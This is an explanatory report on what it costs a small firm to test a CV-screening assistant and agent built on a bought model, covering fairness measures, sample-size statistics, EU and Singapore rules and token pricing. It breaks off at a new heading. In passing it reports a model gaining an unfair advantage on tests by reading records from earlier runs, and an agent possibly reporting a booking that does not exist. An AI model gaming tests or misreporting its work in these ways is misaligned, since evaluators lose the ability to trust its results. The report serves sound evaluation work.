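# Who can afford to evaluate AI applications built on foundation models

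## What a small firm must test when it builds on a bought model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other firms build products on. Most companies cannot afford to train one, so a handful of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models and sell access. Many more firms buy that access to build specific products, such as a summariser of medical reports, an airport help desk or a program that sorts job applications. A downstream deployer is a firm that builds such a product on a model it did not train, or puts such a product into use. The application is the whole product, meaning the model together with its instructions, data, tools, safeguards and the people who work with it.

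Pre-deployment testing, or evaluation, means checking an application against stated requirements before users depend on it. Singapore has voluntary guidelines for it. The European Union will require it, along with much else, for products in sensitive fields such as recruitment. Much of the work is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand, but a firm with ten customers has far less revenue to pay for it.

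### An example firm with two products

A hypothetical firm of 20 people rents a model from a large provider and uses it to build a CV-screening assistant, which it sells to employers. The employers' recruiters use the assistant to screen job applicants. These applicants have no contract with the firm or the model provider, and they may never learn which software read their CVs.

Version A of the assistant sends the model a CV and a job advertisement in a single call and gets back a score with a few lines of reasons. Version B is an agent, an application that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. It scores the CVs, looks up candidates online, writes to them and books interviews in the recruiter's calendar. The software around the model that lets it do this is called the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, says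 that testing "an agent" always means testing the scaffold and the model together.

### Why the application needs a test of its own

Several parts that the model provider has never seen sit between the applicant's CV and the recruiter's screen. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual ones for products built on large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that work with text. An input filter screens or anonymises what goes in. A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions. A store of documents supplies facts the model lacks, and an output filter checks the answer. The firm wrote or configured all of these parts, and any of them can fail.

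The hiring application in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) has an input filter that masks personal information in each CV and puts the rest into a standard format before any model reads it. A provider's bias test with the names left in would be a poor guide to how that application behaves. Masking can also leave clues to the information it is meant to hide. IMDA gives the example of a CV with the phrase "completed National Service", from which a model can infer that the candidate is Singaporean and male. Somebody has to test the whole application, with its filter in place, to find out whether such clues change the scores.

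Customers add text to the prompt too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tests for hiring bias with a plain prompt and again with company names, job locations and descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and treats the second condition as the harder one. An employer using the CV assistant would paste in the same sort of text.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that established techniques work for an application's conventional code and integration logic, but that the model at its core needs its own testing methods. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains why. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, and many differently worded outputs can be equally good, so comparing the answer with one expected string is unreliable. Providers also update their models often, sometimes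 without labelling the new version. A small firm's product can therefore change even when nobody on its staff has touched it.

### The stages of a test

Testing starts with writing down what the product has to do. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris thought it was easy to run tests and compute numbers, but hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. He was speaking about a pilot in which AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testers (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025).

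For Version A, the firm might require that the score separate suitable from unsuitable candidates at least as well as an experienced recruiter does, and that it not change when only the applicant's sex or ethnicity does. Version B must also not write to the wrong person or promise anyone a job, and its searches must avoid facts the employer may not lawfully consider. IMDA advises setting the pass mark before the test, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results. Some requirements allow no known failures, while others can be judged by comparison with human performance or the previous version.

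Fairness forces a choice at this stage, because no product can satisfy every reasonable measure of it at once. Two of the measures in IMDA's guidelines show the difficulty:

- True positive rate: of the candidates who really are suitable, the share the tool recommends, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP counts suitable candidates it recommends and FN suitable candidates it misses.
- Positive predictive value: of the candidates the tool recommends, the share who really are suitable, or TP / (TP + FP), where FP counts unsuitable candidates it recommends.

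The firm can aim for equal true positive rates for men and women, or for equal predictive values. IMDA leans towards equal true positive rates where a person reviews the recommendations and can catch unsuitable ones, and towards equal predictive values where nobody reviews them. The right requirement therefore depends on how closely the employer's recruiters review the recommendations, and the firm selling the tool may have little control over that.

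The firm then needs test cases, each consisting of an input or task and a way to judge the result. To measure accuracy, it needs pairs of CVs and job advertisements, and somebody competent must label each pair suitable or unsuitable. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a case. If they would not, the case is ambiguous and its result is noise.

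A firm can test for bias without labels by changing one detail that ought to be irrelevant and checking whether the outcome changes. *HALF* (2025) starts from 500 pairings of real job advertisements with anonymised CVs from a technology jobs platform. It removes every demographic marker from each CV, then creates six variants by adding a short phrase that combines one of two genders with one of three ethnicities. Including the versions without the phrase, that gives 3,500 CVs for the model to admit or reject. The design is cheap to copy, but few real applicants open with a phrase like "Arab female software engineer". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) comes closer to real recruitment. It uses fictitious candidates for 6,007 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, with four pairs of CVs for each vacancy, or about 24,000 pairs in all. Either set would help the example firm get started,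 but they don't include its customers' advertisements or its own filters.

The firm then tries each case, and each attempt is called a run. Because outputs vary, running each case only once may give misleading results, and the firm needs statistics to decide how many cases and runs are enough. A script is enough to run Version A, but Version B needs a simulated office with a mailbox, a calendar and some web pages, all of which the tester has to reset between runs. Anthropic found that its own model gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left by earlier runs.

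Code, people, or a model judge (an AI model that grades another system's output) can do the grading. Version A's score is a number, so code can do most of the comparing. A person or a model judge needs to assess the tone and accuracy of Version B's letters. The firm also needs to check Version B's bookings against the calendar, since an agent may report a booking that does not exist. Advice differs on how far to grade the steps in between. Anthropic warns against insisting on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The AI Verify Foundation considers checks inside the application necessary for agents. A firm can follow both by leaving the order of steps free and failing any run that includes a forbidden step, such as searching a candidate's medical history, even if the resulting shortlist is correct.

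After grading, someone has to read the failures, because a low score can come from a bad test. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Someone should also read some of the passes, because, as IMDA points out, an application can give the right answer after fetching the wrong documents, and may answer wrongly next time.

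Finally, the firm fixes the problems it found and tests again. It may rewrite the instructions, tighten a filter or switch models. Any of these changes can break something that worked before, so the firm reruns the old test cases along with any new ones. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change, including a change of model. The firm therefore keeps paying for tests as long as it sells the product.

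### What makes a test credible

A credible test has enough relevant cases, grading that someone has checked, and a stated margin of error. Most ready-made material isn't relevant enough. In the Singapore pilot, testers used standard benchmarks for only 5 of the 17 applications, mainly for general risks such as toxic content, and built or generated their own cases for the rest. To check the grading, people mark a sample themselves and compare their marks with those of the code or the model judge.

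EU law distinguishes validation data, which are used to tune a system, from testing data, which are used to evaluate it independently before it goes on the market. A firm that rewrites its instructions to the model until all its test cases pass has used its testing data as validation data, so its perfect score no longer predicts much about how the system will handle the next CV. It needs new cases that its developers have not used.

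A test of a similar product, made by the Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview, gives some idea of what a small firm can manage. The product scores candidates' answers to interview questions. Unlike the example firm, Mind Interview uses an internal model in production, but the testing problem is much the same. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), Fairly AI tested the tool by holding the answers fixed and varying the sex and race in invented candidate profiles. It then applied the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. (If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 60% and the tool fails.) Fairly AI also repeated the scoring and used statistics to work out the minimum number of runs.

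Its quality check was coarser, requiring only that good sample answers score above the mean and bad ones below it. A tool could pass while ranking the middling candidates, probably the majority, more or less at random. The pilot's organisers did not ask for results, so it is not public whether Mind Interview's tool passed. Of the 17 applications in the pilot, 16 were already live, seven of them in beta or with selected users only, so most of these firms had the outside test after launch.

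### Who is responsible in law

Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides the downstream deployer's role between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The 20-person firm is therefore legally a provider, even though it bought its model, and the employer is the deployer. The company that trained the model is also a provider, but of a "general-purpose AI model", which carries a separate set of duties.

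The CV assistant is also a high-risk system, the category that carries the Act's heaviest duties. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes online background checks in this category, along with tools that score and rank candidates, even when recruiters can overrule those tools. It exempts purely logistical interview scheduling. Version B's calendar function would therefore be exempt if the firm sold it separately, but it probably does not exempt a product that also ranks people. These examples come from guidelines that are still in draft, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

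Most of the burden falls on the provider. The employer has lighter duties, which are broadly to follow the instructions for use, have competent people oversee the tool and watch how it performs. It is unclear who is responsible for the result if an employer pastes a batch of CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a specialist product, as the lawyer William Dunning observes in *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute.

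### Testing and paperwork

Dunning separates the substance of the high-risk rules from their procedure. The substance includes risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The procedure is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets those requirements, followed by a CE mark and an entry in an EU database. The rules also require documentation and a quality management system, meaning the firm's written procedures for design, testing, records and correction.

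Only part of this is testing. Running 500 CVs through Version A to see whether it misses suitable women more often than suitable men is testing. Writing up the method, filing the result and recording who approved the release are compliance paperwork. Without that paperwork, a customer or regulator cannot check the firm's account, but a firm can do either without the other. The Singapore pilot accepted only technical tests and excluded process reviews. Cost estimates often combine the two, so a figure for "compliance" may include very little testing.

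Testing can be lacking on the employer's side too. ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes an employer whose chat-based tool gives candidates red, amber or green scores. There is no evidence that the employer periodically checks those scores for accuracy or bias, or counts how often a human reviewer offers a job to a candidate scored red.

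### Paying, profiting and bearing the harm

Whether the 20-person firm can afford a credible test is a separate question from whether the test is worth its cost to the firm. The firm may have the money and still decline if employers cannot tell a tested assistant from an untested one and will not pay more for it. Or the test might earn back its cost by keeping customers, but the firm might be unable to find the money this year.

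Neither answer settles who is harmed if nobody tests. A CV assistant mostly harms applicants who never get an interview, and their loss appears in neither the firm's accounts nor the employer's. The Dutch benefits scandal, which the consultant Pauline Norstrom recounts in the ICAEW article, is an extreme case from the public sector. The authorities used a fraud-detection system without adequately testing it for bias, and it overwhelmingly singled out families from ethnic minorities. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of low-income parents and carers of fraud, and more than 1,000 children went into foster care.

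## How many tests a credible result needs

The cost of a test depends first on the number of test cases, which the 20-person firm can work out before it collects any CVs. That number depends on what the firm wants to tell employers about its product and how sure it wants to be. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but several features of AI products increase the number of cases needed.

### The margin of error on a success rate

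Suppose the firm wants to say that Version A agrees with an experienced recruiter about 90% of the time. It tests n cases and counts the agreements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the cases as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between draws. For a success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

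A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the firm repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a margin of 3 points, it sets 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.03 and solves for n:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cases needed. A margin of 10 points takes 35 cases, 5 points takes 138, and 1 point takes nearly 3,500.

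The formula is least reliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases, and provides a free software library with better methods.

The margin of error also accounts only for chance in picking the test cases, not for kinds of cases the firm never tried. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on most of an established set of customer-service tasks, but between 28% and 61% on newly generated tasks in the same three domains.

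### Rare failures

Version B must not promise anyone a job. If the firm finds no such promise in its test, the formula above gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The firm can instead use the "rule of three". After n independent cases without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true failure rate is f, the chance that all n cases pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, as the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

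To claim that false promises occur in under 1% of cases, the firm needs 300 tests without one. To claim a rate under 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000. No number of tests can support a claim that false promises never occur. If the firm's customers send 50,000 letters a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 500 false promises.

The product's actual failure rate also has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If Version B makes a false promise in 1 letter out of 200, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. With one failure, the firm needs about 475 cases in total to make the same claim.

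Imperfect grading raises the number of tests needed again. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) models the failure rate a judge model reports as the true rate times the share of failures it catches, plus the rate of good results times the share it wrongly flags. If the judge catches 70% of false promises and raises no false alarms, 300 clean verdicts show only that the true rate is below about 1.4%. To show that it is below 1%, the firm would need about 430 clean verdicts, and it would have to check by hand that the 70% is right. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored this uncertainty were 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

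### Comparing two versions

When the model provider releases an update, the firm wants to know whether its own product has become worse. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% is harder than measuring either rate, because both scores are uncertain. The firm must also choose the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. With the customary 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases for each version is:

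n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

With 384 cases per version, the firm would detect the fall only about one time in four.

The firm can reduce the number of cases it needs by running both versions on the same ones, as Miller recommends. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, cancel out, and only the disagreements add noise. Suppose the update breaks 5% of cases and repairs 2%, for a net fall of 3 points. The term in brackets that holds the two rates becomes 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03², and the number of cases needed drops to about 600. The reduction is smaller when the versions disagree more. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this kind of calculation, so the firm doesn't need a statistician.

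Agents can appear to get better or worse when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and scaffold. Scores still varied at a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which models choose words least randomly. If the firm tests Version B once before an update and once after, a 3-point fall may be due to chance.

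### Fairness between groups

A fairness claim needs enough cases in every group. If 384 cases are split evenly between men and women, each group has 192, and the gap between two rates near 90% has a margin of error of 6 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points requires 768 cases in each group.

The true positive rate is calculated only from suitable candidates, so the firm needs 768 suitable men and 768 suitable women. If half of its CVs come from suitable candidates, somebody has to label about 3,070 CVs to find that many. For six groups, combining two genders with three ethnicities, the total rises to about 9,200.

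Small groups are even harder to test. If one CV in 20 comes from a group, a random sample has to be 20 times as large as the number needed from that group, so it makes more sense to collect CVs from each group separately. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to set sample sizes when groups differ in size. The number of groups also doubles with each added attribute that has two values, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that European audits may have to consider several thousand groups.

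*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small to give evidence of bias, however badly a tool treats them. If a tool rejects 80% of all applicants, it will reject all five members of a small group by chance about a third of the time. Even if the tool rejected every member, the group would need at least 14 people before chance became an unlikely explanation.

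Requiring statistical significance gives a firm a perverse reason to test little. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows US guidance in counting a gap as adverse impact only if it breaks the four-fifths rule and is also statistically significant. A tool that passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women meets both conditions. If it passes 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the pass rates stay the same but the gap is no longer significant. The same study argues that where one vendor serves many employers, each position needs its own analysis, so applicants for different jobs can't be pooled to make a larger sample.

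Swapping a single detail in each CV is much cheaper, because each CV serves as its own comparison. Suppose that changing a man's name to a woman's turns acceptance into rejection for 4% of CVs, and rejection into acceptance for 1%. A test would need about 430 unlabelled CVs, each in two versions, to detect this difference with 80% power. But the swap measures only the effect of the name, so it would not show that the tool undervalues suitable women for some other reason, such as a career break.

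### Cases that resemble one another

All these numbers are for independent cases. Ten CVs for the same job advertisement are not fully independent, because if the model misreads the advertisement it may misjudge all ten. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ measures how alike the results are for cases from the same source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The firm multiplies its number of cases by the design effect. With ten CVs per advertisement and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the firm needs 730 cases instead of 384.

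The value of ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. Scores on 100 of the mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates. A small pilot can give a fair estimate of this increase in advance. Qiu's typical prediction from 15 separate questions was a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52.

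Ready-made tests can look larger than they are for the same reason. *HALF* has seven versions of each CV, so it provides closer to 500 cases than 3,500 for judging how a tool will treat new applicants.

### Repeated runs of the same case

Repeated runs of the same task should not be counted as independent tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 runs as independent would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, but the actual standard error was 7.3. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the agent performs on those 20 tasks, but they cannot show how it would perform on other tasks.

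Repeating each case reduces the noise somewhat. In an example of Miller's where the chance of success is spread evenly across cases from 0 to 100%, running each case twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Unlimited runs could cut it by only two thirds. The firm could get the same reduction by running three times as many cases once each.

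The better reason to repeat a case is to find out how reliably the agent does the same thing again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a case succeed, averaged over the cases. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a case, the estimate for that case is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

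In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of an invented shop. Another model plays the customer, and code checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs across 115 retail tasks. Yao and colleagues reported that it succeeded in all eight runs of a task roughly 25% of the time. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, that figure would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

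The gap arises because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks, and completes each of the others 48% of the time, would average 61% on single runs and succeed in all eight runs on 25% of tasks. A single success rate for all tasks could not produce both figures, though other mixtures could. An older model's success rates did vary widely from task to task when it was run at least 40 times on each retail task.

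Newer agents also tend to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its runs on business tasks. It succeeded in all three runs on 40.0% of tasks, compared with the 23% expected if failures were independent. Results for each task were even more consistent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), where an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It failed 63 tasks every time, completed 12 every time and had mixed results on the other 12.

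Some of the bunching may come from bad tests, since an agent will fail a case with a wrong answer key every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. On the remaining tasks and a second benchmark, the paper still found only small improvements in reliability from two years of new models.

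For the example firm, bunching determines which candidates the failures affect. If Version B books 90% of interviews correctly, every candidate may face a one-in-ten risk, and a recruiter who notices a mistake can try again. Or the agent may handle most candidates perfectly and always fail those in another time zone, so trying again doesn't help and the same people keep losing out. Eight runs per case can distinguish between these possibilities, which one run cannot, but they also multiply the bill by eight, as Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes.

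### Case counts for the example firm

| What the firm wants to say | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| Version A agrees with recruiters about 90% of the time, within 3 points | 384 labelled pairs of CV and advertisement |
| An update has not lowered that rate to 87% | about 600 on both versions, or up to 1,770 if their results are unrelated |
| Version A recommends suitable men and suitable women equally often, within 3 points | 768 suitable candidates of each sex |
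| Changing the name on a CV does not shift acceptances by 3 points | about 430 CVs, each in two forms |
| Version B completes about 90% of its tasks, within 3 points | 384 tasks |
| Version B completes a given share of tasks eight times out of eight, within 5 points | 384 tasks, or 3,072 runs |
| Version B makes a false promise in under 1% of tasks | 300 tasks without a failure |
| Version B makes a false promise in under 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks without a failure |

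The firm can use the same cases to test several claims. About 3,070 labelled CVs would cover every claim in the table about Version A, and 384 tasks would cover every claim about Version B except the one in the last line. If many of the CVs share an advertisement, the number of CVs needed could easily double.

None of these formulas depends on the size of the firm. A company with 20,000 employees that made the same claims about the same kind of product would need the same number of cases. It might need more if its customers recruited for a wider range of jobs, but not in proportion to its sales. A firm with 1,000 customers that labels 3,070 CVs labels about three per customer, while a firm with ten customers has to label 307 per customer. The small firm can reduce the number only by claiming less, for example by accepting a margin of 10 points instead of 3, or by making no claims about smaller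 groups of applicants.

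## What it costs to run the tests, from single answers to agents

The firm can check nearly all of those claims with about 3,070 runs of Version A and 3,072 of Version B. The Version B runs cost roughly 25 times as much because the agent calls its model dozens of times where Version A calls it once. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that Anthropic puts at roughly four characters of English. The tokens a model writes (output) usually cost about five times as much as those it reads (input).

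### Published bills

The fullest public account of what agent tests cost is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks (public sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Most of the results come from a single run per task because the team could not afford more. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times would have cost about $320,000.

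Costs varied widely around that average. According to Hugging Face, one pass through GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and reasoning, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. A pass through τ-bench's 50 airline tasks cost between $0.31 and $180, or from under a cent to $3.60 a run. Much of the difference comes from model prices. At the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

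The cost also depends on the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in another scored 40% for $1,577. Because the models differ too, we can't tell how much of this ninefold gap comes from the scaffold. Hugging Face cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, and attributes the spread largely to the choice of scaffold.

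Higher spending often brought little improvement. In HAL, the most expensive model was among the best-value options on only one of the nine benchmarks. Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The example firm could therefore save money on both testing and daily operation by choosing a cheaper design, but it would still have to test the same scaffold it sells.

Tests of single answers could once be expensive too. HELM, a 2022 comparison of language models on 42 kinds of task, cost $85 to $10,926 for each model accessed through a paid service.

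All these totals are higher than what one firm has to pay, because benchmark teams compare many models while the firm tests one application. HAL's $40,000 covered at least 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, or under $300 each. One of the two agents tied for the top airline score (56%) on Princeton University's *HAL* website cost $11.36 to test. The paper's figures are also somewhat too high for one coding scaffold, because Kapoor and colleagues used the full price for text that the provider had billed at a discount.

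But the $11.36 test is imprecise. With 50 tasks tried once each, a score of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Why an agent reads so much

A model has no access to its earlier calls, so the scaffold normally resends the whole history at every step. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length. Oz works for a software vendor, but the claim is easy to check.

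Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of s tokens and each step adds t tokens to the history, such as a web page or a letter. The first call reads s tokens, the second s + t, and the last of L calls reads s + (L − 1)t. The total is:

input tokens = L·s + t·L(L − 1)/2

Version A makes one call and reads 3,000 tokens, enough for the instructions, a job advertisement and a CV. If Version B starts with the same 3,000 tokens, adds 1,000 per step and rereads everything at each step, it reads 525,000 tokens over 30 steps, or 175 times as many. Doubling the number of steps to 60 would nearly quadruple the total, to 1.95 million.

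A large document is especially expensive if it enters the agent's history early. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper contains about 125,000 tokens. If a candidate's portfolio of that size is added at the fifth step, the agent reads it again in each of the remaining 25 calls, which adds more than 3 million tokens to the run. A scaffold that replaces the portfolio with a short summary avoids most of this cost, but the summary may leave out something that matters to the candidate.

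Most providers now offer prompt caching, in which they store the beginning of a prompt and charge much less to read it again, as long as it has not changed. On OpenAI's price list from late November 2026, a million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, cost $2.00 normally, $2.50 when the provider stores them for 30 minutes, and $0.10 when it reads them back from storage.

In the 30-step example, only 32,000 of the 525,000 input tokens are new text, and the rest are repeats. Caching cuts the input cost from $1.05 a run to 13 cents, with 8 cents for the new text and 5 cents for the repeats. The cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but slowly. At these prices and with a modest amount of output, the repeats make up more than half the total cost only beyond about 150 steps.

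The discount depends on the scaffold and on how soon each prompt follows the last. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of each prompt, for example, no two prompts begin the same way and the firm pays full price. A simulated candidate answers a letter within seconds, but a real one may take two days, and by then the stored text has expired. Each run of Version B may therefore cost more in real use than in the test.

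### The simulated office

Version B's simulated office costs money to run, on top of the model fees. The firm can host the office in a container, a small isolated computer rented for the length of each run. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes of its smallest container, or about $92 for 3,072 runs. HAL's larger tests used hundreds of rented machines at once, which shortened the work from weeks to hours.

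Live web searches cost $10 per thousand at OpenAI, so three searches a run would add $92, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. Using a stored copy of the pages is cheaper and makes a better test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on websites that keep changing, because a later run would face a different task.

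A model can play the candidates who answer Version B's letters, just as one plays the customers in τ-bench. According to Rabanser and colleagues, each of those customers gets an identity, a history and a set of preferences. If a candidate writes five short replies per run and reads 3,000 tokens before each, the replies cost about $138 for the whole test at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. Simulated people also make mistakes, as in HAL's example of a customer who asks for a refund when the script says to keep the booking. A tester who doesn't notice such a mistake will wrongly blame the agent.

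A model judge can check the record of each run for forbidden steps. Grading a 33,000-token record with GPT-6.1 Sol costs under 8 cents, or about $233 for all 3,072 runs. The judge needs to read each record only once, so this cost rises in proportion to the number of steps, not with its square.

Grading can cost more than the run if the judge is expensive and has many criteria to check. Hugging Face gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers and a judge checks 8,316 criteria. Each attempt cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it cost $66 with a small judge model and would have cost about $830 with a large one.

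### The example firm's bill

The firm can now estimate its model fees by assuming that Version A writes 500 tokens per CV and Version B writes 500 per step, including hidden reasoning, which providers charge as output. The table uses OpenAI's late-November prices for a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive model.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, 3,070 CVs once each | $2 | $34 | $169 |
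| Version B, 384 tasks once each | $6 | $107 | $631 |
| Version B, 384 tasks eight times each | $50 | $858 | $5,050 |
| The same 3,072 runs without caching | $184 | $3,690 | $18,400 |
| Version B, 30,000 tasks once each | $490 | $8,380 | $49,300 |

The choice of OpenAI makes little difference. Anthropic charges the same $2 for input and $10 for output with its Sonnet 5.5.

Testing Version A would cost less than $100 on the mid-priced model, even with the name-swapped CVs and a repeat of the whole set after an update. Google and Anthropic both offer half-price processing if the firm sends the CVs as a batch and waits for the answers. Batches suit Version B less well because each step needs the result of the one before.

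For Version B on the mid-priced model, the containers, simulated candidates and grading add about $460 to the $858, bringing the total to about $1,320, or 43 cents a run. Running the full test every month would cost nearly $16,000 a year. A 20-person firm can probably afford that, though the sum is no longer trivial. It would cost about $12,900 each time to support the claim that false promises occur in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, and several times as much on the most expensive model.

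The step sizes are guesses, and the firm should measure its own. If each step added 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000, which is plausible for an agent that reads web pages, the cost would rise from $858 to about $1,550. An agent that gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches a limit can cost far more than a typical run, so a pilot of 20 or 30 tasks is a better basis for a budget than a formula. The firm may also need to ask the model provider for a higher spending limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier.

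### Falling prices and longer tasks

Model prices have fallen quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. About a year later, it charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, which is 73% less. Opus is no longer the company's most expensive line, but the model above it, Claude Fable 5.2, is also cheaper than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50. At OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

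The discount for repeated text has also grown, which helps agents most. Anthropic used to charge a tenth of the normal input price for reading stored text. It now charges a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

Small firms can't count on every price falling, however. Google has announced that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 per million input tokens. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 by half in September 2026 but decided not to.

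No published study seems to compare falling prices with the growing length of tasks, but by the token formula, an agent's tasks would have to double or triple in length within a year to cancel out the fall in price. Without caching, the 30-step run that cost $9.00 on Opus 4.1 costs $2.40 on Opus 5.5, and $9.00 now covers about 62 steps. With caching on both models, the budget for 30 steps now covers about 98.

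Version B's tasks are unlikely to grow that fast, since booking an interview takes about as many steps as it did last year. Better models also do less unnecessary work. On Princeton University's leaderboard, an Opus 4.1 agent scored 51% on CORE-Bench for $412, and a newer Opus 4.5 agent with a different scaffold scored 78% for $87.

The situation is different for those who test the most capable models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that tests of security skills are becoming too expensive as they use more computing power. Testers also have costs unrelated to tokens. One testing company told Axios that a harder version of a hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A recruitment firm has no such expenses, but its tests would also need more computing power and cost more if it turned Version B into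 an agent that ran a whole recruitment campaign for weeks.

### Teams of agents

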